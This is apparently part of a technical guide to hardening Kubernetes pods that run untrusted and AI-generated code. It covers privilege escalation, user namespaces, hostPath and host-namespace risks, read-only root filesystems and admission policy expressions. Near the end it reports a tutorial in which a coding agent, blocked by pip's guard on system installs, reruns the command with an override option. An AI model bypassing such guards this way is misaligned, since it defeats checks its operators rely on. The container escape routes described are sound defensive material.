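A process that starts as an ordinary user in a container may later gain more privileges. On Linux, a program file can carry a set-user-ID bit, which makes the program run as the file's owner no matter who starts it. The `sudo` command relies on this bit to run as root. A file can also carry capabilities, which the program receives when it starts. If the image includes a flawed program of either kind, a script can exploit it to gain root inside the container. If the image is untrusted, someone may have deliberately put such a program there.

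Since Linux 3.5, a process can set a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops the kernel from granting it extra privileges when it starts another program. Kubernetes' design document *No New Privileges* explains that child processes inherit the flag and that no process can remove it. The flag also lets an unprivileged process put stricter seccomp filters on its children, which helps a service confine each script separately.

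In a pod specification, `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` makes the runtime set `no_new_privs` before it launches the container's command. If the field is missing, Kubernetes allows privilege gains, so the Restricted profile requires an explicit `false`.

The `allowPrivilegeEscalation` setting does less than its name suggests. In *Stop worrying about ‘allowPrivilegeEscalation’*, Christophe tested it with a root-owned set-user-ID program in a container that ran as user 1000. The program became root inside the container when the setting was `true` and failed to change identity when it was `false`. According to the blog post, `true` does not by itself let a process escape the container or gain rights in the cluster, and `false` neither stops an attacker who exploits the kernel nor affects a process that is already root.

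Christophe concludes that most teams have more urgent work than changing this setting. That advice is about ordinary applications, where an attacker must find a flaw before running any code. In a pod that runs untrusted code, the attacker can already run code, and a spreadsheet script doesn't need `sudo`, so there is little reason to leave the setting at its default.

### Running as an ordinary user

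Without a user namespace, root inside a container is also user 0 to the host's kernel. Dropping capabilities removes most of root's special powers, but the process still runs as user 0. If it escapes the container or reaches the node's files by mistake, it has whatever access those files' permissions give root.

`runAsUser` sets the user ID for a container's processes and overrides the user named in the image. `runAsNonRoot: true` makes the kubelet refuse to start the container if its user ID would be 0. The Restricted policy requires `runAsNonRoot: true` and forbids `runAsUser: 0`, but it lets a pod omit `runAsUser` and rely on the image. It makes sense for the kubelet to check the image's user, because the API server never opens the image. If the image gives a user name instead of a number, the kubelet can't verify that the user isn't root and refuses to start the container, which often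 surprises teams that are new to Restricted. Setting `runAsUser` to a nonzero ID avoids the problem.

Neither standard has a rule for groups. If a pod sets `runAsUser` but not `runAsGroup`, its primary group may be 0, the root group, in which case its processes can use any file that the root group can use. By default, the runtime also adds any groups that the image's `/etc/group` file lists for the user. An untrusted image could therefore put user 1000 in a group that has access to a shared volume. Setting `supplementalGroupsPolicy: Strict` limits a pod to the groups in its specification. Kubernetes lists containerd 2.0 and CRI-O 1.31 as the first versions of those container runtimes to support this setting.

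The following security settings satisfy Restricted and add an explicit group policy:

```yaml
spec:
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 1000
    runAsGroup: 1000
    supplementalGroupsPolicy: Strict
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: script
    image: registry.example/python-runner:1.4
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
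      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
```

The last two settings exist only at container level, so every container needs its own values, including init containers and any proxy that a webhook adds. The user and seccomp settings can be specified once for the whole pod, but a container's own value overrides the pod's. A custom rule that checks only the pod-level field will miss a container that sets `runAsUser: 0`.

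The Restricted policy does not apply its rules on privilege escalation, seccomp and capabilities to pods that declare Windows as their OS, because these features are specific to Linux. Since v1.24, kubelets reject pods whose declared OS doesn't match the node's, so declaring Windows does not bypass the rules on a current Linux node.

### Seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux and `/proc`

Baseline forbids only an explicit `Unconfined` seccomp profile. If a pod specifies no profile, the kubelet's `seccompDefault` setting determines whether the container gets the runtime's default filter. The API server can't check that setting when it admits the pod, which hasn't yet been assigned to a node. Restricted removes the uncertainty by requiring an explicit `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` profile.

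Capability rules are weaker when a container has no seccomp profile. Kubernetes' *KEP-127* (2021), the design proposal for user namespaces in pods, points out that a process without a profile can call `unshare` to create its own user namespace and hold every capability inside it. Those capabilities don't apply to the host, but they let the process use kernel code that is normally reserved for administrators and may contain flaws. Neither dropping `ALL` nor setting `no_new_privs` prevents this. Default seccomp profiles usually block the call for containers that lack `SYS_ADMIN`.

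`Localhost` selects a profile file that an administrator placed on the node. Admission can check the file's name but not its contents, so a `Localhost` profile that allows every system call still passes Restricted. In a namespace for untrusted code, a custom rule can accept only `RuntimeDefault`, or `RuntimeDefault` and `Localhost` profiles from a short list of known file names.

For AppArmor, both standards accept an empty field, `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost`. If the field is empty, the container gets the default profile on nodes with AppArmor enabled and no profile on other nodes. An explicit `RuntimeDefault` is stricter because the pod can't run on a node without AppArmor. A custom rule that requires `RuntimeDefault` is useful if every node in the cluster uses AppArmor, but it would keep every pod from running on nodes that use SELinux instead.

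The SELinux rule lets a pod use one of four types, such as `container_t`, and forbids it from setting the SELinux user or role. It does not restrict the `level` field, which many systems use to separate containers. A pod could copy another pod's level and lose that separation, so a policy for untrusted code should let the runtime assign the level.

The `procMount` field controls whether the container runtime hides some paths in `/proc` and makes others read-only. `Default` keeps these restrictions, and `Unmasked` removes them without granting the rest of privileged mode. Both standards require `Default` for pods without a user namespace. The protection depends on the runtime applying the restrictions correctly, and runc has had flaws in how it does this.

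### User namespaces

A user namespace gives a pod its own set of user IDs, so that root inside the container is an unprivileged user on the host. Setting `hostUsers: false` in the pod spec enables it. The feature became stable in Kubernetes v1.36, and most images work with it unchanged.

The kubelet assigns each pod a block of host IDs, 65,536 by default, that no other pod on the node uses. It reserves IDs 0 to 65535 for the host itself. If a pod's block starts at 131072, the host ID is always 131072 plus the ID inside the container:

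| User inside the container | User on the host |
|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 131072 |
| 1000 | 132072 |
| 65535 | 196607 |

A process that escapes as root therefore runs as user 131072 on the node, which owns none of the node's system files or other pods' processes. An operator can check the mapping by reading `/proc/self/uid_map` inside the container. For this pod, the file shows `0 131072 65536`, meaning that container ID 0 maps to host ID 131072 and the mapping covers 65,536 IDs. Without a user namespace, it shows `0 0 4294967295`.

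When a pod has its own user namespace, its capabilities apply only inside that namespace. `SYS_MODULE` has no effect, `SYS_ADMIN` works only on resources that belong to the pod's user namespace, and `NET_ADMIN` covers the pod's own network. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* reports that several vulnerabilities rated high or critical were not exploitable in pods that used the feature.

Files in mounted volumes are an exception to the mapping. The kernel translates IDs as it mounts the volume, so a file that container user 1000 creates belongs to user 1000 on disk, not to 132072. This avoids changing the owner of every file whenever a pod starts, and it allows pods with and without user namespaces to share a volume. It also lets root in the container act as root on files in any host directory the pod mounts, so the ban on hostPath volumes is still necessary with user namespaces.

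#### Flaws that user namespaces leave open

A user namespace is a feature of the shared kernel, so it cannot protect against flaws in that kernel. The Kubernetes announcement for v1.37 states this and recommends keeping seccomp and other hardening in place. A pod with `hostUsers: false` and extra capabilities may have more ways to attack the kernel than a pod with neither, because each capability lets the pod reach more kernel code. The namespace limits what a capability can legitimately do, but that limit fails if the code behind the capability is faulty.

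The kubelet and the container runtime still run as root on the node, so an attacker who tricks one of them into acting on the host can gain root there. A separate feature, KubeletInUserNamespace, lets these components run as an ordinary user. It reached beta in v1.37 and is enabled by default, but it has no effect until an administrator builds the node inside a user namespace.

The pod's token, network access and memory use stay the same in a user namespace.

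#### Requirements on the node

Kubernetes lists Linux 6.3 as the practical minimum because that version added ID translation for tmpfs, the in-memory file system that holds secrets and service-account tokens. The node also needs at least containerd 2.0 or CRI-O 1.25, and at least runc 1.2 or crun 1.9. Every file system that the pod mounts must support ID translation, which currently rules out NFS, a common choice for shared storage.

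A pod with a user namespace can't use raw block devices, and it can't share the node's process list or inter-process communication. The API server also rejects the pod if it uses the node's network, unless an administrator enables an experimental feature described in Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* (2025).

Older software may ignore `hostUsers: false` without an error, which leaves root in the container as root on the node. Kubelets before v1.25 ignored the setting, and so did containerd 1.6 and earlier, according to containerd documentation hosted by Google. Current kubelets refuse to start the pod if the runtime doesn't support user namespaces. Because a control plane may work with nodes up to three versions older, the Kubernetes project considers v1.33 the first control-plane release for which every supported node either creates the user namespace or fails to start the pod.

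#### How the Pod Security Standards change

For pods with `hostUsers: false`, both Baseline and Restricted stop checking `runAsNonRoot` and `runAsUser`. Baseline also allows `procMount: Unmasked`, but Restricted still forbids it. The standards relax these rules because no user in such a pod corresponds to a privileged user on the host.

Kubernetes introduced this relaxation in v1.29 as an option, and administrators had to ensure that every node supported user namespaces. The current documentation describes it as normal behaviour. An operator may therefore add `hostUsers: false` to harden a pod and unintentionally disable the check that kept it from running as root. To keep both protections, the namespace needs a custom rule that requires `runAsNonRoot: true` even for pods that set `hostUsers: false`.

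KEP-127 planned two further changes. It would have let Baseline pods with user namespaces add any capability, and it would have made `hostUsers: false` compulsory under Restricted. The current documentation lists neither, so a cluster that wants user namespaces for untrusted code has to require them itself. The expression for a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is short:

```
has(object.spec.hostUsers) && object.spec.hostUsers == false
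```

The first half matters because a pod that omits the field uses the host's user IDs.

### Agents that install packages or build images

The usual objection to these rules is that coding agents need root. An agent working on a real project may have to install a database client with `apt`, and system package managers are designed to run as root.

Many package installations don't need root. Python and JavaScript packages can go into a directory that the agent's user owns, and an operator can prebuild an image with the compilers and libraries that most tasks use. Both approaches let the pod meet the Restricted Pod Security Standard. Pods using prebuilt images also start faster than pods that install the same packages every time, though someone has to maintain the images.

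For the remaining cases, a user namespace lets the agent be root only inside the container. According to the Kubernetes documentation, tools such as `apt` and `yum` then work normally, but they may still fail under Restricted. Restricted relaxes its user ID rules for these pods but not its capability rules, so root has almost no capabilities. A package manager typically needs `CHOWN`, `DAC_OVERRIDE`, `FOWNER`, `SETGID` and `SETUID` to unpack files and switch users. Baseline allows all five.

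These agents can reasonably run in a separate Baseline namespace. Custom rules there would require `hostUsers: false`, the `RuntimeDefault` seccomp profile and `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false`, and would make every container drop `ALL` and add back only the five capabilities. The agent starts as root, so it doesn't need `sudo`. A few packages will still fail, such as those that need `SETFCAP` to attach capabilities to their own files. The operator can add that capability or put the package in the image.

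Building container images without privileges is harder because a builder has to assemble a file system and run commands inside it, much as a container runtime does. The traditional method runs a complete Docker engine in a privileged container, which lets untrusted code take control of the node.

The simplest alternative is to run the builder outside the agent's pod, in a build service that takes the agent's source files and returns a finished image. The service then has to isolate each build, because a build file is untrusted code that can contain arbitrary commands. This lets the operator confine builds in one place, away from the agent's credentials and working files.

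Some builders can run without host privileges inside a user namespace. Kubernetes v1.37 can run a nested cluster in a pod with `hostUsers: false` instead of `privileged: true`, using containerd 2.1's support for writable cgroups. Such programs often need `SYS_ADMIN` within the user namespace, an unmasked `/proc` or a looser seccomp profile. With `hostUsers: false`, Baseline allows the unmasked `/proc`, and it allows a looser seccomp profile if an administrator has placed it on the node as a `Localhost` file. Baseline does not allow a pod to add `SYS_ADMIN`, so if a builder needs that capability, the operator has to set the Kubernetes namespace to Privileged and write custom rules for everything else, starting with a ban on `privileged: true`.

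This is much safer than a privileged container because root in the pod is an ordinary user on the host. It still gives untrusted code wide access to the shared kernel, so these pods belong on nodes that run nothing sensitive or under a sandboxed runtime. In a sandboxed runtime, most of these privileges apply to a separate kernel.

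## Host namespaces and hostPath mounts

A container that runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities can still reach much of its node if its pod shares the node's namespaces or files. Setting `hostNetwork`, `hostPID` or `hostIPC` to true puts the pod in one of the node's Linux namespaces, and a `hostPath` volume mounts a file or directory from the node into the pod. Baseline forbids all four, and generated code almost never needs them. Most software that does need them is part of the cluster, such as network plugins and log collectors.

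### The node's network: `hostNetwork`

A pod normally has its own network interfaces, address and ports. With `hostNetwork: true`, it uses the node's instead. Some programs on a node listen only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, and require no password because only local software is supposed to be able to connect. A pod on the host network can connect to all of them, according to Elastic's *Kubernetes Pod Created With HostNetwork* (2022), a rule for detecting such pods. If the pod also has the `NET_RAW` capability, it may be able to watch other pods' traffic on the node.

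The host's network namespace also contains the node's abstract Unix sockets, which local programs use to communicate. These sockets have no file, so file permissions can't stop a container from connecting to them. On a cloud machine, a pod in this namespace may also be able to fetch the node's cloud credentials from the provider's metadata address, even if the operator has blocked that address for ordinary pods.

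Network policies often don't work for pods that use the host network. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* leaves the behaviour undefined. Some network plugins can recognize a host-network pod's traffic and filter it like any other pod's, but most treat it as traffic from the node. A rule that blocks all outgoing connections from a namespace then has no effect on the pod. Other pods on the same node also lose some protection from it, because a NetworkPolicy always allows traffic between a pod and its own node.

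The same limitation can block legitimate traffic. In 2019, an administrator reported to Red Hat that a policy meant to allow traffic from ingress pods, which bring outside requests into the cluster, blocked it instead. The policy selected the ingress pods by namespace, but they used the host network, so the rule didn't match them. An administrator can allow the nodes' IP addresses instead, but that also allows all other traffic from those addresses.

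Network plugins, kube-proxy (which sets up each node's routes to services), some ingress controllers and some monitoring agents use the host network for good reasons. The security company Trend Micro recommends a separate policy for such pods, available only to a limited set of users and service accounts.

### The node's processes: `hostPID`

With `hostPID: true`, a container can see every process on the node, including the kubelet and the processes of other pods. Any user can normally read a process's command line, and some programs take passwords as arguments.

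When a pod has `hostPID`, its processes can see every process on the node, and the kernel decides access mainly by user ID. A process can send signals to other processes with the same user ID and can usually read their environment variables, where many applications keep credentials. Two unrelated pods can safely run as user 1000 while each has its own process namespace. If one of them has `hostPID`, a script in it may be able to stop the other pod's program or read its secrets. Root in a container with `hostPID` can also send signals to the kubelet unless AppArmor, SELinux or a user namespace prevents it.

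Security agents that look for suspicious processes need `hostPID: true`, as do some profilers and monitoring tools. Developers who only want to debug one container from another in the same pod can set `shareProcessNamespace: true`, which lets the pod's containers see each other's processes. The Baseline and Restricted Pod Security Standards both allow this, but it is a poor choice if one container runs untrusted code and another holds credentials.

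### The node's shared memory: `hostIPC`

Programs on the same machine can exchange data through shared memory, semaphores and message queues. A pod with `hostIPC: true` shares these objects with the node, and usually the node's `/dev/shm` directory as well. The pod can read or change data there if permissions allow, which may expose node software and other pods that use `hostIPC`. Pods without this setting have their own IPC namespaces, so their shared memory stays separate.

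Few system pods need `hostIPC`, though some GPU-sharing services use it to coordinate processes from several pods. Machine-learning developers more often request it because their container's `/dev/shm`, typically 64 MB, is too small for programs that load data in parallel. Mounting a memory-backed `emptyDir` volume at `/dev/shm` fixes this without sharing anything with the node. Containers in the same pod already share an IPC namespace, so they don't need `hostIPC` to communicate with each other.

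### Node files: `hostPath`

A `hostPath` volume specifies a path on the node. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Use HostPath volumes*, the kubelet checks the path before the container starts, then bind-mounts it. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory available at a second path without copying it, so a change made through either path is immediately visible through the other.

The optional `type` field of a `hostPath` volume determines what the kubelet checks at the path before mounting it. For example, `Directory` requires an existing directory, and `DirectoryOrCreate` makes the kubelet create one if nothing is there. By default, the kubelet checks nothing. None of these values limits which paths on the node a pod can mount.

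| Path on the node | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| `/var/log` | System logs and the output of other pods |
| `/var/lib/kubelet` | The kubelet's credentials and other pods' secrets and tokens |
| `/etc/kubernetes` | Cluster credentials and, on many nodes, the static pod directory |
| `/proc` | Information about the node's processes and kernel |
| `/run/containerd/containerd.sock` | Control of the container runtime |
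| `/` | All of the above |

File permissions still apply, so a container that runs as an ordinary user can't open files reserved for root. But they are a weak safeguard because a pod's author can give that user any group ID, including one that can read the node's logs.

#### Read-only mounts

A read-only mount prevents the container from changing files but not from copying them, so it does not stop an attacker from stealing credentials. Elastic's *Kubernetes Pod created with a Sensitive hostPath Volume* lists the tokens of more privileged pods among the data a container could obtain from the host's file system.

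Some files may also remain writable under a read-only mount because, on Linux, it does not cover other file systems mounted beneath it. If a pod mounts the node's `/mnt` read-only and the node has a writable disk at `/mnt/backup`, the container can still write to the disk. Setting `recursiveReadOnly: Enabled` makes the nested mounts read-only too. According to Kubernetes, this setting became stable in v1.33 and needs Linux 5.12, a compatible runtime, `readOnly: true` and no mount propagation. The pod fails if the node can't meet these requirements. With `IfPossible`, the pod starts anyway and the nested mounts may be writable, so a policy should accept only `Enabled`.

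Mount propagation determines whether later mounts are shared between the node and the container, and it is off by default. With `HostToContainer`, file systems that the node later mounts inside a directory mounted in the container also appear in the container. `Bidirectional` also makes the container's own mounts in that directory appear on the node. Kubernetes allows it only in privileged containers because it can damage the node's operating system.

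#### Runtime sockets

A container runtime receives instructions through a socket, a special file that programs connect to. These requests bypass admission, so a process that can use the socket can ask for a new container with any settings, including a privileged one with the node's whole file system mounted. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because connecting to a socket does not modify the file system.

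SonarSource, which makes code-analysis tools, recommends never mounting the Docker socket in a pod. Developers often mount it to build container images, but a separate build service is a better way to do that.

#### Why a list of allowed paths is weaker than a ban

An operator may want to allow only harmless host paths, such as `/data/cache`. Kubernetes' *Volumes* warns that this restriction works only if every mount is also read-only, because a container with write access may be able to get around it. The API server checks only the text of the path, not the node's disk. A container can add symbolic links to a writable directory after that check, and software on the node may follow them outside the approved directory.

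An admission rule that accepts every `hostPath` starting with `/data` also accepts `/database`. Even an exact match doesn't guarantee the same contents, since the path may hold test files on one node and customer files on another. Kubernetes also doesn't count data in a `hostPath` volume towards the pod's temporary storage use, so a runaway script can fill the node's disk.

Lists of forbidden paths are even weaker. One version of Elastic's rule matches 14 exact paths, including the Docker and CRI-O sockets, but omits containerd's usual socket. The rule also detects mounts rather than blocking them, and it runs every five minutes, so a short script may finish before the mount is detected. For pods that run untrusted code, the simplest rule is Baseline's complete ban on hostPath volumes. The ban is still necessary under gVisor and Kata Containers because both can pass a mounted host directory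 into the sandbox.

### Host ports, probes and kernel parameters

Baseline has three further rules that limit what a pod can do with the node's network and kernel.

**Host ports.** Setting `hostPort` opens a port on the node's address and forwards connections to the container. This lets untrusted code answer at an address that other machines may trust, and it can prevent another pod from using the same port. A Kubernetes Service can usually provide a stable address instead. The Baseline standard recommends banning host ports but permits a list of known ones. Pod Security Admission implements only the ban, so an operator who needs to allow specific ports has to enforce Baseline with another tool.

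The `host` field in a probe or lifecycle hook can send a request to another server instead of to the pod. A probe is a health check that the kubelet performs, often by sending a request to the container. A lifecycle hook runs after a container starts or before it stops, and can also send a request. Because the kubelet sends these requests from the node's network, a pod's author could use the field to contact a server that the pod's own NetworkPolicy blocks. The result of a probe would also reveal whether the server answered. Since v1.34, Baseline has required the field to be absent or empty.

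**Sysctls** are settings of the running kernel. Kubernetes classifies a sysctl as safe if it applies separately to each pod or container and can't affect others on the node. Baseline allows nine network sysctls and one for shared memory. The kubelet refuses unsafe sysctls unless an administrator has enabled them on the node. But if an administrator enables one for a trusted database, the kubelet will accept it from any pod on that node, and only an admission policy can keep it out of untrusted pods.

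Code running inside a pod can't change any of these fields. The rules matter most when an agent can submit pod specifications or a service copies a user's settings into them.

### Volume types that Restricted permits

Restricted accepts eight types of volume:

| Type | What it provides |
|---|---|
| `configMap` | Configuration files |
| `secret` | Credentials stored in the Kubernetes API |
| `downwardAPI` | Information about the pod itself |
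| `projected` | Several of these sources in one directory |
| `emptyDir` | Temporary space that starts empty |
| `persistentVolumeClaim` | Storage that can outlive the pod |
| `ephemeral` | A storage claim created and deleted with the pod |
| `csi` | Storage supplied directly by an installed driver |

The only volume type Baseline bans is `hostPath`, so a pod can name a network file server directly in an `nfs` volume. Because the node connects to that server, the pod's NetworkPolicy normally doesn't filter the traffic.

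The history of `gitRepo` volumes shows the value of listing the allowed volume types. A `gitRepo` volume copied a Git repository into a pod. When Kubernetes removed the type in v1.36, InfoQ (2026) reported that attackers could use it to run code as root on the node. Restricted rejected `gitRepo` because it wasn't on the list of allowed types, but Baseline never banned it. Kubernetes v1.35 disables `gitRepo` by default but lets an administrator turn it back on, so operators of older clusters should check that setting or reject the type with a custom rule.

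Inline `csi` volumes need more care than the other permitted types. CSI, the Container Storage Interface, lets vendors supply storage drivers, whose node components usually run in privileged containers. A pod that uses a driver directly can pass it settings, and Restricted doesn't check which driver it uses. On OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, an administrator can label each driver with a security level. Red Hat's *Pod security profile warning* shows that users get a warning if the driver's level is more permissive than their namespace's warning level. On other clusters, a custom rule can list approved drivers:

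```
!has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
  !has(v.csi) || v.csi.driver in ["secrets.example.com"])
```

### Persistent volumes backed by node directories

A pod can mount a node directory without having a `hostPath` field in its specification. A PersistentVolume is an API object that describes a piece of storage, and a PersistentVolumeClaim is a request for one. The pod's specification contains only the name of the claim, which both standards allow. The path is in a separate object:

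```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: PersistentVolume
metadata:
  name: shared-files
spec:
  storageClassName: ""
  capacity:
    storage: 1Gi
  accessModes: ["ReadWriteOnce"]
  hostPath:
    path: /srv/shared
```

Once Kubernetes binds a claim to this volume, any pod that uses the claim gets `/srv/shared` from its node. Pod Security Admission doesn't check the volume behind the claim, and a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't look up the claim or the volume while it checks a pod. A user who can create PersistentVolumes can therefore mount any host directory in a Restricted namespace.

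Kyverno's *Restrict Volume Types* describes the Restricted profile as limiting non-core storage to volumes defined through PersistentVolumes. This is sensible if only administrators define those volumes. PersistentVolumes don't belong to a namespace, and Kubernetes' built-in roles for namespace users don't allow creating them. A custom role or a self-service portal may allow it, so operators should check both.

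Permission to create StorageClasses needs the same restriction. A StorageClass defines how Kubernetes creates volumes on demand, including the storage driver and its settings. Some drivers create volumes from directories on the node, and the class may determine where those directories are. Someone who controls the class may then be able to choose the path without creating a PersistentVolume by hand.

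The wrong pod can also mount a volume that an administrator created for a test. Kubernetes binds a claim to any available volume that meets the claim's requirements, and a claim can request a volume by name. A volume's `claimRef` field reserves it for one claim. Volumes with the `Retain` policy keep their data after a user deletes the claim, so an administrator has to erase the data before giving the storage to someone else.

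A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can check the volumes themselves if its match rules cover `persistentvolumes`:

```
!has(object.spec.hostPath) &&
(!has(object.spec.local) ||
 object.spec.local.path.startsWith("/mnt/disks/"))
```

Most clusters lose nothing under the first condition, because Kubernetes supports `hostPath` PersistentVolumes only for testing on a single node. The second allows `local` volumes, which give pods access to a node's disks and have legitimate uses in databases. The slash at the end of the path keeps it from matching names such as `/mnt/disks-old`. A `local` volume can point to an ordinary directory, so its advantage over `hostPath` is that the administrator chooses the location.

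The new rule won't affect existing volumes. This command lists them with any node paths they use:

```
kubectl get pv -o custom-columns=NAME:.metadata.name,HOSTPATH:.spec.hostPath.path,LOCAL:.spec.local.path
```

Operators can also scan configuration files before deployment. A Datadog check looks for `hostPath` in PersistentVolumes as well as in pods and pod templates.

### Replacements for host access

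Most requests for host access from ordinary applications have a safer alternative.

| Reason for the request | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Temporary files | `emptyDir` with a size limit |
| More shared memory | Memory-backed `emptyDir` at `/dev/shm` |
| Configuration and credentials | `projected` volume |
| Files that must outlive the pod | Claim served by a CSI driver |
| Models, datasets or tools | Image volume |
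| Log collection | Standard output, read by a node agent |

An `emptyDir` has no size limit by default, so the specification should set `sizeLimit`. Files in a memory-backed `emptyDir` count against the memory limit of the container that writes them.

A projected volume lets the operator choose which items the pod receives. It can also contain a service-account token, so the operator should check the volume's sources before using it for untrusted code.

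A PersistentVolumeClaim served by a CSI driver keeps a coding agent's workspace files when the pod moves to another node. A separate claim for each customer prevents one customer's agent from reading another customer's work. The driver still needs privileges on the node, but the agent's pod does not.

Image volumes mount the contents of a container image as a read-only directory. They became stable in v1.36 and let an operator update a model or a set of tools without rebuilding the main image. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024) gives language-model weights as one use, recommends limiting image volumes to trusted registries, and warns that existing image policies need updating. A rule that checks only the containers' `image` fields will miss `spec.volumes[*].image.reference`, so a pod could mount files from any registry. The volume types documented as allowed under Restricted do not include image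 volumes, so operators should test whether their cluster accepts them under that policy.

### Separate namespaces for node agents

Some software needs host access. For example, Elastic's monitoring agent runs on every node and mounts `/proc`, `/etc/kubernetes` and `/var/log`. Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* defines Pod Security labels that apply to a whole namespace, so allowing one such agent means lowering the security level for every other pod in its namespace.

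Node agents therefore need their own namespace, with `enforce` set to Privileged. Only cluster administrators and the automation that installs the agents should be able to create or change pods there, whether directly or through Deployments and other objects that create pods. Opening a shell in these pods should require the same level of trust. The service that starts untrusted code should have no permissions in this namespace.

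Custom rules should then restore the standard checks that the agents can meet. A log collector usually needs no privileged mode, `hostPID` or host network. A policy can limit its host paths to an exact list:

```
!has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
  !has(v.hostPath) || v.hostPath.path in ["/var/log"])
```

A second rule should require `recursiveReadOnly: Enabled` on every mount of those volumes, in main, init and ephemeral containers. A path list is reasonable here because trusted people write the specifications and the rule mainly catches mistakes. An agent that needs more access than the others should have its own namespace so that its exceptions don't apply to the others.

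Documentation for such agents sometimes describes a mount as safe only because it avoids accidental damage. OKD's documentation describes it as safe to mount the node's whole file system at `/host` inside a container, whereas mounting it at the container's own root directory could corrupt the node. Any code in the container still has access to the node's files through `/host`.

System namespaces are a poor place for untrusted pods. According to Red Hat, Pod Security Admission does not work in `default`, `kube-system` and several other system projects on OpenShift, so it would not check a pod created in `default` by mistake.

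Pods in different Kubernetes namespaces can run on the same node. An agent that runs on every node, such as a log collector, therefore also runs beside the untrusted code, and an attacker who escapes a container can use the agent's credentials. The agent's service account should have only the permissions it needs, preferably without access to secrets or the ability to create pods. A log collector also reads text that untrusted code has written, so it needs security updates promptly even if it is configured correctly.

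## Writable root filesystems and service-account tokens

A pod can meet the Restricted Pod Security Standard and still let generated code rewrite the programs in its container and authenticate to the cluster's API. The Pod Security Standards have no rule at any level for `readOnlyRootFilesystem`, which makes a container's own files read-only, or for `automountServiceAccountToken`, which controls whether a pod automatically receives an API credential. Restricted also allows `secret` and `projected` volumes, both of which can contain credentials. A namespace for untrusted code needs custom rules for all of these. It also needs a network rule for one credential that no pod field can remove.

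### The container's writable layer

A container image is a stack of read-only layers, each containing some of its files. When the runtime creates a container, it puts an empty writable layer on top and presents the stack as one directory tree, the root filesystem. If a process changes a file from the image, the kernel copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy. Other containers created from the same image still read the original.

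The runtime deletes a container's writable layer when it deletes the container. A restart also produces a fresh layer, because the kubelet replaces a crashed container with a new one. Changes to the root filesystem therefore last seconds in a short-lived code interpreter but may last weeks in a coding agent's pod.

Setting `readOnlyRootFilesystem: true` in a container's security context makes the runtime mount the container's root filesystem read-only. Code in the container then can't replace the Python interpreter or one of its libraries with an altered version, or leave a file among the installed programs for a later process to load. This matters most when a service keeps one pod running and sends each new script into it, because one customer's script could otherwise change the interpreter that runs the next customer's script.

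File permissions already provide some of the protection of a read-only root filesystem. *XI Commandments of Kubernetes Security* (2020), a review of recommended practices, warns that a container without a security context may run as root and have write access to the root filesystem. A container that meets the Restricted standard runs as a non-root user, who normally can't change root's files in `/usr`. A read-only root filesystem also protects files that the user owns and directories that everyone can write to, which vary by image.

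The setting also matters less if every script gets its own pod, because no later process uses the same container. The technology blog DevToCash recommends this design in *AI Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes* (2026), along with several further limits, including a read-only filesystem.

A read-only root filesystem does not stop untrusted code from running. Python can execute a program held only in memory, such as text it just received over the network. Code can also save a program to a scratch volume and run it from there, because volumes keep their own read and write settings. The shared-memory directory `/dev/shm` normally stays writable too. Blocking file execution on the scratch volume would achieve little, because Python only needs to read a script to run it.

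### Scratch space with size limits

Most programs fail if they can't write anywhere. Python libraries keep caches in the home directory, and many tools expect a writable `/tmp`. This part of a pod specification provides both on size-limited `emptyDir` volumes:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
  - name: script
    image: registry.example/python-runner:1.4
    workingDir: /work
    env:
    - name: HOME
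      value: /work
    securityContext:
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
    resources:
      limits:
        cpu: "1"
        memory: 1Gi
        ephemeral-storage: 1500Mi
    volumeMounts:
    - name: work
      mountPath: /work
    - name: tmp
      mountPath: /tmp
  volumes:
  - name: work
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 1Gi
  - name: tmp
    emptyDir:
      medium: Memory
      sizeLimit: 128Mi
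```

Kubernetes enforces these limits in different ways:

| Where the script writes | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Writable layer and container logs | `ephemeral-storage` | The kubelet evicts the pod |
| `emptyDir` on disk | `sizeLimit`, and the pod's total `ephemeral-storage` | The kubelet evicts the pod |
| `emptyDir` in memory | `sizeLimit`, and the container's memory limit | The write fails at `sizeLimit`, or the kernel kills a process at the memory limit |

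The kubelet measures disk use at intervals, so a fast script can briefly exceed its limit before the kubelet evicts the pod. The node needs some spare disk space to hold the excess. If the pod belongs to a Job, the Job controller normally replaces it after an eviction, and the new pod runs the same script again. Setting the Job's `backoffLimit` to 0 prevents that.

An `emptyDir` volume lasts as long as its pod, so a file that one script leaves in `/work` is available to the next script in that pod, even if the container crashes and restarts in between. `readOnlyRootFilesystem` doesn't prevent this, so a service with multiple customers should start a new pod for each one.

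A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can require the read-only setting with this expression:

```
object.spec.containers.all(c,
  has(c.securityContext) &&
  has(c.securityContext.readOnlyRootFilesystem) &&
  c.securityContext.readOnlyRootFilesystem)
```

Init and ephemeral containers need the same check. A further expression can require a size limit on every `emptyDir` and cap its value, since an author could otherwise write `10Ti`:

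```
!has(object.spec.volumes) || object.spec.volumes.all(v,
  !has(v.emptyDir) || (has(v.emptyDir.sizeLimit) &&
    quantity(v.emptyDir.sizeLimit)
      .compareTo(quantity("2Gi")) <= 0))
```

Ready-made policies may not require a read-only root filesystem or a disk limit. Agent Sandbox, which Google announced in November 2025 as a Kubernetes subproject, adds an API object called Sandbox for running agents. Its *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* requires CPU and memory limits, but the policy's list of controls includes neither of these rules.

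### Agents that install packages

The main drawback of a read-only root filesystem is that agents can't install software in the usual places. In a tutorial from the developer community Collabnix, an agent tries to install the Python package httpx with pip, Python's installer, but pip blocks the installation because the operating system manages that copy of Python. The agent then repeats the command with an option that overrides the block, and pip installs the package in the system's Python directories. With a read-only root filesystem, the second attempt would also fail.

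Agents can avoid this by creating a virtual environment, a separate directory for Python packages, on the scratch volume. JavaScript's npm installs into the project's directory by default. The operator has to allow enough space, because a machine-learning framework can take up several gigabytes.

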